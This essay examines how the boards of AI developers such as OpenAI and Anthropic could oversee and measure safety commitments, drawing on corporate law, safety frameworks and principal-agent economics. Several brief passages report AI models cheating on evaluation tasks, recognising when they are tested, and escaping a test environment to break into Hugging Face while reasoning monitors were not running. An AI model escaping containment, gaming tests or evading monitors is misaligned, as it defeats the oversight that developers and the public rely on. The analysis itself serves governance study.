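# Measuring how well the boards of AI developers oversee safety commitments

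## Boards, safety commitments and the meaning of oversight

Board oversight of AI safety commitments means directors checking that their company keeps its promises about the risks of its AI models. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to hold back any model that they cannot make safe enough. Their directors have the legal power to hold executives to these promises, but outsiders struggle to tell whether they use it well. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little. Publishing more would help only up to a point. Even a reader with every board paper would need a standard for judging the board, and for many safety promises nobody has agreed on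 one.

### Who runs a developer and who watches

A company's management consists of its chief executive and other senior executives, who work full time and make the everyday decisions. The board of directors sets the company's main priorities and can replace the chief executive, but many directors work part time and have other jobs, so they depend on management for most of what they know about the company. In an ordinary company, the shareholders, who own it, elect the directors.

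Anthropic, like many large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the business of a corporation is managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" allow directors to let executives run the company while remaining responsible for it themselves. In *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware therefore describes the directors' duty as managing the company or overseeing its management. It adds that directors owe the company loyalty, which means putting its interests before their own, and care, which means informing themselves before they decide.

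A board may also delegate work to a committee of its members. Delaware law lets it delegate almost all of its authority this way, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*. Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Two people can examine test results in more depth than a full board can, but the other directors then rely on what those two report to them.

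Both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company. Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other groups only so far as doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The Delaware Code requires a PBC's directors to balance those financial interests with the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects and the public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's public benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

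This wording requires directors to consider more interests but provides no method for weighing them against each other. The same part of the Delaware Code also provides that a director owes no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Someone who would be harmed by a badly tested model therefore cannot claim, on that ground alone, that the directors owed them a duty. A mission of this kind will probably also be much harder to measure than profit, as the Associated Press observed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, published by Boston 25 News.

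Some developers have another body above the board. Anthropic has a trust that elects directors and has no financial stake in the company. OpenAI has a non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26% of the commercial company and can appoint and remove all its directors, Stokel-Walker reports. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so they oversee a business that they help direct. Aprill doubts that they can ignore its potential profits.

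### What developers promise, and what oversight of it means

A safety commitment is a public or contractual promise by a developer about how it will assess, limit or report risks from its models. The most detailed commitments are in safety frameworks, documents in which developers set out which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other developers followed. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a news report of May 2025, describes how these frameworks commonly work. The developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself across the internet or helping a novice to make a biological weapon. The results determine the model's risk level, and the developer promises not to release the model until its safeguards are adequate for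 that level.

At OpenAI, an executive judges whether the safeguards are good enough. An internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, Stokel-Walker writes, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on release. At Anthropic, it is less clear from outside who decides. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the company's prospectus requiring such decisions to go to the board.

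A board can oversee a release without approving it. Board oversight here means that directors get information about management's conduct, question it and have problems corrected. Suppose a company plans to release a model in three weeks. The directors ask for the results of the tests that the framework requires and find that the staff skipped two of them for lack of time. The executives explain that the tests are slow and rarely find anything, but the directors are not persuaded. They insist that the staff run the tests before release, and later check that this happened. Oversight could have failed at any of these steps. If the directors had never seen the list of tests, they would not have known to ask about the missing ones, and if they had accepted a promise to run the tests soon without checking, the staff might never have run them.

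*Governance of AI*, a memorandum by Marks, Abrash and Probst for the accounting firm Deloitte, similarly describes the board's role as "overseeing and challenging management". The challenging is harder to observe from outside, since most of it takes place in closed meetings.

### Safe models, kept promises and good oversight

People who ask whether an AI developer has good governance may be asking whether its models are safe, whether the company keeps its commitments, or whether its board oversees well. These questions are easy to confuse because their answers often agree, but the answers can differ. A company might keep every promise and still release a dangerous model, because the promises were weak or because nobody foresaw the danger, while another might break a promise without causing harm.

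A dispute over one of Anthropic's models shows how much the questions can differ. In 2023 the company promised to define level four of its AI Safety Levels, which are grades of risk and protection, by the time it reached level three. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level-three protections. Obsolete reported that the policy then in force lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" for level four that the original promise had included. Anthropic answered that the 2023 text was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for level four.

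Whether Anthropic kept its commitment depends on whether one applies the 2023 text or the later one, and reasonable people could argue for either. Even if Obsolete was right, that would not mean Claude Opus 4 was dangerous; Anthropic had concluded that the model did not need fourth-level protections. Nor would it show how the board had acted. The directors may have examined the change and agreed to it for good reasons, or they may have approved it without scrutiny. To find out, one would need to know what information they received and what they asked.

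Good results can mislead in the same way. A developer may have careful engineers who run every test on time while its directors barely read their board papers. Its models would be as safe as the engineers could make them, and its compliance record would look excellent. This might last only until a commercial deadline conflicted with the engineers' care, because nobody above the executives would be paying attention.

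### Four boards, with and without an accident

Outcomes are a flawed way to grade a board, as a thought experiment with four cases shows. A diligent board might suffer a serious accident or escape one, and so might an idle board.

| | Serious accident | No serious accident |
|---|---|---|
| Diligent board | The directors saw the test results, pressed on the gaps and had them fixed. The model then failed in a way that no existing test could reveal. | The directors did the same work, and nothing went wrong. |
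| Idle board | The directors approved a summary that they had not read. A gap that the staff knew about led to harm. | The directors did just as little. Careful staff, or luck, prevented any harm. |

Judging boards only by outcomes wrongly ranks a diligent board that had an unlucky accident below an idle board that had none. The idle board would deserve to be replaced if anyone could see how little it had done.

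A company's safety outcomes give some evidence of how diligent its board is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a serious accident has a 5% chance of happening in any year under a diligent board and a 10% chance under an idle one, and an observer initially thinks the two kinds of board are equally likely. After a year without an accident, the probability that the board is diligent is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, so the observer has learned almost nothing. If there is an accident, the probability falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or one in three. That is a substantial change, but an observer who blamed the board would still have a one-in-three chance of blaming a diligent one.

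A longer record helps, but slowly. If the risks stay constant and each year is independent of the last, ten years without an accident raise the probability that the board is diligent to about 63%. The record is weaker evidence for rarer disasters. If the yearly risk is 0.5% with a diligent board and 1% without one, ten clean years raise it only to 51%. No AI developer will have ten comparable years, since its models and often its directors change much faster than that. Nobody would want the harms that most worry the people who write safety frameworks to happen often enough to provide a sample.

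People do tend to judge real boards by outcomes. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) argues that the board achieved the opposite of its aim, because the directors and leading researchers who cared most about safety have since left.

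That may be correct as an account of the consequences, but it does not show whether the directors had good grounds on the day, or whether they had questioned management properly beforehand. The case is also an awkward test of safety oversight, since an independent review found, as Stokel-Walker notes, that a breakdown in trust prompted the dismissal, not concern about AI safety. The critic can still fairly argue that directors who remove a chief executive ought to consider whether the decision will hold, and that a reversal within four days is a reason to ask whether they did. An investigator can use a bad outcome in this way to decide what to examine, but must base the grade on what the examination finds.

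Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He was writing about companies, where results matter for their own sake. A board has to be judged mostly by its behaviour, which is much harder to verify from outside than results are.

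### What a good measure needs

A measure of board oversight needs to be valid, meaning that boards that oversee better score higher. It also needs to be reliable, meaning that two competent assessors would give the same board about the same score. And it should resist gaming, so that a board cannot raise its score without improving its oversight.

These requirements are hard to meet together. The number of hours a board spends on safety in a year is a reliable measure, because two assessors with the same minutes would agree on it almost exactly. But its validity is doubtful, because a board can spend six hours listening to a presentation and ask nothing. It is also very easy to game, since the chair need only lengthen the meetings. An expert's opinion of how hard the directors pressed management, based on the minutes and interviews, comes closer to measuring oversight. But a second expert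 might well disagree, and a company that expects such a review can start to write its minutes for the reviewer.

Ordinary companies have made little progress even on the easier task of measuring what management does with AI. For its *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) in the United States asked people who serve the boards of American public companies which steps their boards had taken to oversee AI. Of the 146 respondents, 62% said that the full board had set aside time to discuss AI, 49% that it had assessed the risks, and 27% that it had written AI oversight into its committees' charters. Nine respondents, about 6%, said that the board had established metrics for management reporting on AI. When NACD (2025) put the question to private companies, 10 of 65 respondents said so. NACD advises boards to adopt "clear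 metrics", according to an NACD press release (2025).

These are companies in general, not AI developers. In the following year's edition of the survey (NACD, 2026), 35% of respondents' companies were in finance and industry and 9% were in information technology and communications. Most such firms buy and use AI, and the boards of companies that build the most capable models have far more reason to demand figures. The survey also records only whether respondents said metrics existed, not whether the metrics were any good. Still, it is a fair sign of normal practice. Boards now commonly discuss AI but still rarely ask management for regular numbers on it, and a board that receives no regular numbers leaves less evidence for anyone who later wants to judge its work.

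Several kinds of evidence could fill the gap for AI developers. Directors can assess themselves, since they know the most about their own work, but they also have the most reason to judge it leniently. Companies can track indicators, such as the number of incidents or overdue safety tests. An assessor can examine a board's structure, meaning its independence, legal powers and resources, or try to reconstruct its conduct from minutes, letters and court files. Companies also publish information voluntarily. Anthropic (2026), for example, keeps a public page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, and it chooses what to include and how to word it. Outside groups use such material to make scorecards that compare developers. Auditors examine internal company records that the public never sees, and the value of an audit depends a good deal on who chose the auditor and who receives the report.

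## Which safety commitments can be measured

Developers' safety frameworks contain some promises that a director could check with a calendar and others that depend almost wholly on someone's judgment. Some promises commit the company to dated or countable acts, such as reviewing the framework every year. Others set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. A third kind requires the company to judge that its safeguards are sufficient, and a fourth states a mission-level goal, such as benefiting humanity. OpenAI's main framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, and the agreements behind the company's restructuring include examples of all four.

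### Dated and countable acts

OpenAI promises to review the Preparedness Framework "for continued sufficiency at least once a year", as Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out. A director could ask when the last review took place, who did it and what they decided to change. An outsider has less evidence, because OpenAI promised only to review the text and potentially update it, and a review that changed nothing would keep that promise without leaving any public trace.

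In September 2026 the published text was 17 months old and still did not reflect OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025, which placed the Safety and Security Committee, the body that can halt a release, under the non-profit's board. A careful yearly review would have caught the omission. Perhaps nobody carried one out, or perhaps OpenAI was saving the corrections for a larger rewrite; the directors could find out by asking.

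OpenAI also undertook to update the framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines as a capability that "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". The 2025 text set out no safeguards for such models because the update was going to supply them. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and it promised to revise the framework. By the time Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September, OpenAI had classed Astra as Critical but had not published the revision.

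OpenAI did protect Astra in the meantime, with measures including isolated testing environments and extra monitoring. The critics object that it improvised these measures instead of following a standard written in advance. That criticism seems fair, and the lapse was easy to foresee. A board that had asked every quarter whether the section on Critical models was ready would have known long before August that it wasn't ready.

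### Capability thresholds

Thresholds look almost as easy to check as dates. OpenAI has two, High and Critical; Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels; and Anthropic has AI Safety Levels. OpenAI describes a High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm". A director can ask which tests the staff ran, what the results were, and who concluded that the model was above or below the threshold.

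Reaching that conclusion from the results takes a lot of interpretation. For AI self-improvement, the High threshold is an impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher" a highly capable assistant, according to the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. No test measures that directly, so someone has to estimate how much the researchers would have done without the model, and two honest people could give very different estimates. The post also notes that the framework gives no details of OpenAI's capability tests. The post can say only that High cyber capability "probably" triggers safeguards against misaligned behaviour when OpenAI uses a model widely inside the company. A part-time director may also struggle to tell what a threshold requires.

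Even a precisely defined capability score can vary widely with the scoring rules. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

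Counting a cheating attempt as a failure lowers the estimate, and counting it as a success raises it. Either choice is defensible. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to, and finding a way around a test is a skill that matters for safety. Suppose a company had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. One scoring rule would put GPT-5.6 Sol well below that threshold, and the other two would put it well above. Management could pick the convenient rule without falsifying anything, and directors who saw a single figure would not know that management had chosen between rules. Directors would need to see the whole range, and preferably to have agreed on the rule before the results came in.

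### Sufficient safeguards and missions

Once a model crosses a threshold, the company has to decide whether its protections are good enough. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". For a model with Critical capability, it applies the same standard during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI does not define how small the remaining risk has to be. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

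Directors can still check how the company reached its judgment. They can ask what OpenAI's internal risk group, the Safety Advisory Group, recommended, what evidence it relied on, whether any member disagreed, and whether the chief executive followed the advice. They can also require management to define failure in advance. For example, management might commit to holding a release if hired attackers defeat the safeguards in more than one of 200 attempts. For that release, the promise would then be nearly as easy to check as a deadline. The one-in-200 threshold would still be a judgment about acceptable risk, but management would have set it before seeing a result it might want to explain away.

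*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) bases its conclusion on an affordance analysis, which examines what a policy's wording requires and what it merely allows. The finding concerns the framework's text, and OpenAI has sometimes acted cautiously without a firm rule. The company paused internal training in 2026 and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But a director could not use the framework to determine whether the pause was long enough.

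In the same post, published on 18 November, OpenAI describes newer procedures that are partly easier to check. A model now needs one safety review to move from sandboxed research, where it is cut off from outside systems, to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anyone with access to the files could count the reviews and safety cases. Whether the protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access" is still a judgment. OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, so nobody could use that sentence to show a broken promise if a decision never reached the committee.

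Mission-level goals are the hardest to measure. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, "benefits all of humanity", and no director can test a release against that. But OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware add a narrower rule that, on safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission and not the stockholders' financial interests. A director could read the papers for a release decision and see whether management had argued from revenue or from a rival's launch date. This check would be less likely to catch people who wrote the papers carefully. It also depends on which decisions the rule covers, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

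### Companies can rewrite their standards

A developer writes its own safety framework and can change it, so a developer with a perfect compliance record may simply have withdrawn the commitments it was about to break.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed two of its four risk levels, Low and Medium. OpenAI explained that two clear thresholds would correspond to specific operational commitments. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the revision, concedes that the lower levels perhaps had no practical effect, since every decent new model would reach Medium anyway, but argues that they helped people think about how dangerous a model was. They might also have shown a board that a model was approaching High. The revision also moved persuasion out of the framework. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through other means, such as its rules on political campaigning and its investigations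 of misuse. Those means may work well, but a director checking compliance with the framework would no longer come across the risk.

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document beside the first. It designed OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, and the European Union's AI Act. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and lists what OpenAI left out or weakened:

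| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models with Critical capability | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and on stress tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards suffice | Not given this responsibility |
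| Models used inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly outside its scope |

OpenAI explained in its announcement of the new document (2026) that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. This is plausible, since lawyers commonly advise companies to put no more than the law requires into a document that regulators can enforce. The critics' inference is also reasonable, because OpenAI left its more demanding promises out of the narrower document, which it can be penalized under SB 53 for breaking. A board that takes those promises seriously has more reason to enforce them itself, and its directors should be clear about which document they are holding management to.

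OpenAI promised in August to revise its Preparedness Framework, but the revision seems not to have appeared by early December 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. Directors could track that figure monthly, but it measures how much computing the monitoring uses, not how much misbehaviour it catches. OpenAI has kept using the framework's levels. In November it rated a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and released it only to vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

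Anthropic changed a more basic promise, the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The news site Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace.

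That headline has not proved literally true. Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. But the new policy changes how a director could enforce a pause. Directors previously had to decide whether the safeguards were adequate, and now they must also decide whether Anthropic has a significant lead, which depends on rivals' unreleased models that they have never seen. Management has to defend both judgments, but if the board accepts that the lead is too small, the state of the safeguards no longer obliges the company to stop.

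### Perplexity as a basis for thresholds

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that might make thresholds firmer and comparable between companies. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called on developers to compare their models by perplexity. On 30 November Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and wanted developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. They regard perplexity, together with other evaluations, as the most promising basis for the thresholds.

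Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The calculation uses the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = the average of −ln *p* over all tokens in the text

Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives each correct token. Lower scores are better. If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average of −ln *p* is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

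The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that log-perplexity on OpenAI's main evaluation text fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce striking results in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 across the three models, so small drops in the score have accompanied large gains in ability. Pachocki expects further abilities to emerge at around 0.7 but does not know which.

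A limit based on perplexity has advantages for a board. Perplexity is a single number that the company already computes, and management would find it harder to dispute than the value of an imaginary research assistant. If rivals published comparable scores, Anthropic's directors would also have some evidence of whether the company had a significant lead. However, scores are hard to compare because developers use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, explained that Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model with OpenAI's only because it used the same tokens and had OpenAI's permission to use its test text.

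The score also misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model gets rewards for solving problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, does not depend on this later stage. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. He compared the losses of several models with their scores on an index of capability, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures for OpenAI's models:

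| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had acknowledged the underlying weakness. According to Mint's *Explained*, one of his caveats was that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Kaplan adds that developers could manipulate the score, and that a limit on pretraining alone might push them towards more reinforcement learning, where faulty rewards can teach a model to cheat. The measure would then reward something other than safety.

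A better capability measure would remove some of these problems, but a board still could not use it to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. Suppose two companies have identical models. One keeps its model off the internet and monitors everything it does, while the other gives its model open internet access and monitors nothing. Both models would have the same perplexity and score the same on any test of ability, but the second company's model would be far more dangerous.

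In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors meant to read the models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The models' perplexity, a capability score, would have been the same if the monitors had run. Directors can use such scores to decide when to ask about safeguards, but they need evidence about the safeguards themselves to get the answer.

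OpenAI's proposal includes a vague condition on safeguards. Pachocki wants developers to stay below a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, perhaps a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he had not specified the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he also did not name a first limit or a date. Altman and Brockman added that the first threshold should depend on whether developers can still monitor their models reliably.

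Developers can partly measure this by having a model attempt forbidden actions in a test and counting how many the monitor catches. Kaplan favours testing directly whether models can evade monitoring. But according to IT之家, he concedes that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally, where a monitor that reads written reasoning will not see it. Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, in which lower is better, fell from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 model to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns against taking this improvement at face value, because the models have also become better at recognising when someone is testing them.

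## The agency problem when performance is poorly measured

To find out whether safeguards work, directors usually have to ask the executives and engineers who built them. Those people know more about the safeguards than the directors do and may have reasons to give a flattering answer. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the agent doing the work knows more about it than the principal who wants it done, and may have different goals.

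### Directors are agents too

An AI developer contains a chain of principal-agent relationships. The public, or whichever group the company's mission names, relies on the board to hold the company to its promises. The board relies on the executives, who rely on their staff. The directors are therefore both the executives' principals and the public's agents, and their work is at least as hard for outsiders to check as the engineers' work is for the directors. The public is a principal only in the economist's loose sense, because it has no matching legal claim on the directors.

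A good deal of information can get lost between a safety test and the board. The engineer who ran the test knows how hard she tried to make the model misbehave. Her manager knows what she wrote down, the chief executive has read the manager's summary, and the board gets one line on a slide. If each person leaves out a few doubts, the directors can end up more optimistic than the engineer without anyone having lied.

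Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined agency costs. Edmans (2021), in *What Stakeholder Capitalism Can Learn from Jensen and Meckling*, describes them as the welfare lost when managers do not act in shareholders' interests. Adam Smith had already described the problem, and Jensen and Meckling quoted his remark that company directors manage "other people's money" and will not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Agency costs also include whatever the principal spends on checking on managers. A sensible board will tolerate some slackness, because catching all of it would cost more than it saved.

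Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and checking the result. They called proposing and carrying out "decision management", and approving and checking "decision control". They hypothesised that when managers do not bear the financial results of their own decisions, the organisations that survive give decision management and decision control to different people, with a board at the top of the control side.

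At OpenAI, management approves releases, and the Safety and Security Committee has to notice a problem before it can intervene. A board that had to approve every release would at least know about each one.

### Organisations without owners

In an ordinary company, shareholders can judge the managers at any time by the share price. If the managers do badly enough, an outsider can buy up the shares or win a shareholder vote and replace the board. Fama and Jensen thought that this threat allowed corporate boards to include insiders and experts whom the managers had nominated. But the threat protects shareholders' money, and a skipped safety test affects the share price only if investors hear about it and expect it to cost the company money.

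Nobody owns OpenAI's non-profit parent or Anthropic's trust, so the people who run them do not face even that threat.

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), Henry Hansmann explained why people might want an organisation without owners. Someone who gives money for famine relief cannot see whether the food arrived. The owners of a relief company could send less food and keep the difference, so the donor prefers a non-profit, which is not allowed to pay profits to the people who control it. Hwang and Lund call this account, known as contract failure, the leading economic theory of non-profits in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025).

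People who want safe AI are in much the same position as the donor, because they cannot inspect the safeguards. Barring owners from taking profits removes one motive for cheating these people, but managers may have others. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy than companies. *Agents Without Principals* adds that, without shareholders demanding profits, an organisation can become wasteful or subsidise activities that its supporters would not pay for if they could see them. At OpenAI, the ban on paying out profits binds only the Foundation, while the commercial company has ordinary investors.

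Fama and Jensen argued that non-profits need stricter boards because nobody can take them over. These boards generally have few voting insiders, and the outsiders are often large donors who serve without pay, which shows other donors that they take the job seriously. OpenAI's overlapping boards depart from this pattern. Fama and Jensen also described how university trustees, who are rarely experts in research, compensate by relying on reviews by scholars elsewhere and appointing deans and presidents for fixed terms, so that formal evaluations happen even if nobody has complained. Directors who cannot interpret a capability test could use both methods.

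Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, was less confident in non-profit boards. He observed that they seldom answer to anyone outside and that their "murky missions" make managers hard to reward. In his model, the most valued workers gradually get their way as the organisation grows richer, and he found signs of this among hospital doctors and university professors. He expected that boards would have most control over things they can easily see, such as salaries and new buildings, while staff would press for things that are harder to measure. The staff revolt that helped return Altman to OpenAI in 2023 at least fits his account of powerful workers.

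Yet Glaeser found that these organisations still did their basic jobs reasonably well, probably because they had to compete for customers and donors. That is only partly reassuring about AI developers. Customers soon notice if a model writes bad code, but they are much less likely to notice that a release has slightly raised the chance of a disaster, especially one that would mostly hurt other people.

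### Noisy measures and distorted measures

Principals who cannot watch the work itself have to judge it by some measure, which can be noisy or distorted. A noisy measure is right on average but varies by chance. For example, if a company hires people to attack its model for a week, the number of successful attacks depends partly on whether someone happens to have a good idea that week. A distorted measure rewards actions other than those that serve the real goal. Staff can raise the number of safety tests they complete by choosing easy ones, even if the count is accurate. More data reduces noise because luck averages out over many weeks of attacks, but it doesn't reduce distortion because staff can keep choosing easy tests.

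Noise makes incentive pay expensive. Suppose an agent receives a fixed salary plus a bonus of *b* for each unit of measured output, and measured output equals her effort plus a random error with variance *σ*². She dislikes risk to a degree *r*. In the standard model that Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out, the uncertainty in her pay costs her *rb*²*σ*²/2. If a unit of effort is worth 1 to the company and effort *a* costs her *a*²/2, the best rate is:

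*b* = 1 / (1 + *rσ*²)

With no noise, the company should pass on the full value of her work. The best rate falls to a half when *rσ*² is 1 and to a tenth when it is 9.

Real companies do not always behave this way. *The Tenuous Tradeoff Between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2000) argued that pay for results is often more common where uncertainty is greater. A firm that knows what its workers should be doing can assign tasks and watch them, while a firm that does not know leaves the choice to the workers and pays for results. A board that knows little about how its safety team should spend its time might likewise rely on results, even when they are a poor guide.

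### When a bonus drives out unmeasured work

Most jobs involve several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics feared that teachers would drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

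The same thing can happen when an employee divides her effort between shipping a product and making it safe. Suppose she puts effort *t*₁ into shipping and *t*₂ into safety. She willingly gives 10 units of effort in total and splits them however her manager asks. Beyond 10 units, total effort *t* reduces her utility by (*t* − 10)²/2. The value to the company is 4√(*t*₁*t*₂), so work on either task is worthless without some work on the other.

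With no bonus, the manager asks for an even split. The employee gives 5 units to each task, and the value is 4√25, or 20.

Now the company offers a bonus of 2 for every unit of shipping and cannot measure safety. She works 12 units, the point beyond which another unit of effort would cost her more than 2. Effort on safety earns no bonus, so she puts all 12 units into shipping. The value is 4√(12 × 0) = 0, and the company owes her 24 in bonuses. A smaller bonus would not help, because any positive rate still pays her more for shipping than for safety.

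If the company could measure safety perfectly and paid 2 for that as well, she would again give 12 units but would not mind how she split them, so the manager could ask for 6 and 6.

| Bonus per unit of effort | Shipping | Safety | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 for shipping | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 for shipping and 2 for safety | 6 | 6 | 24 |

The intermediate case is a safety measure that is right on average but noisy. Both rates must still be equal, and the best common rate is 2 / (1 + *rσ*²), where *σ*² is now the noise in the safety measure alone. If *rσ*² is 9, the company should pay only 0.2 per unit for each task, even though it measures shipping perfectly. This illustrates Holmstrom and Milgrom's general finding that the worse a company measures one task, the less it should pay for any other task that competes for the same person's attention. A board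 could therefore have good reason to weaken a revenue bonus even when the revenue figures are completely accurate.

The fall from 20 to 0 depends on some strong assumptions. Pay rises in a straight line with measured output, and the agent can switch effort between tasks at no cost. She does some work without a bonus, and she follows instructions when she has no preference about how to split her effort. The neglected task is so important that everything fails without it. A safety engineer would probably resist becoming a salesperson, and a company that neglected safety would still sell something for a while. With milder assumptions, the bonus still pulls effort away from safety, but less of it. The agent's dislike of risk is not an essential assumption, because Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage can be best even for an agent who does not mind risk.

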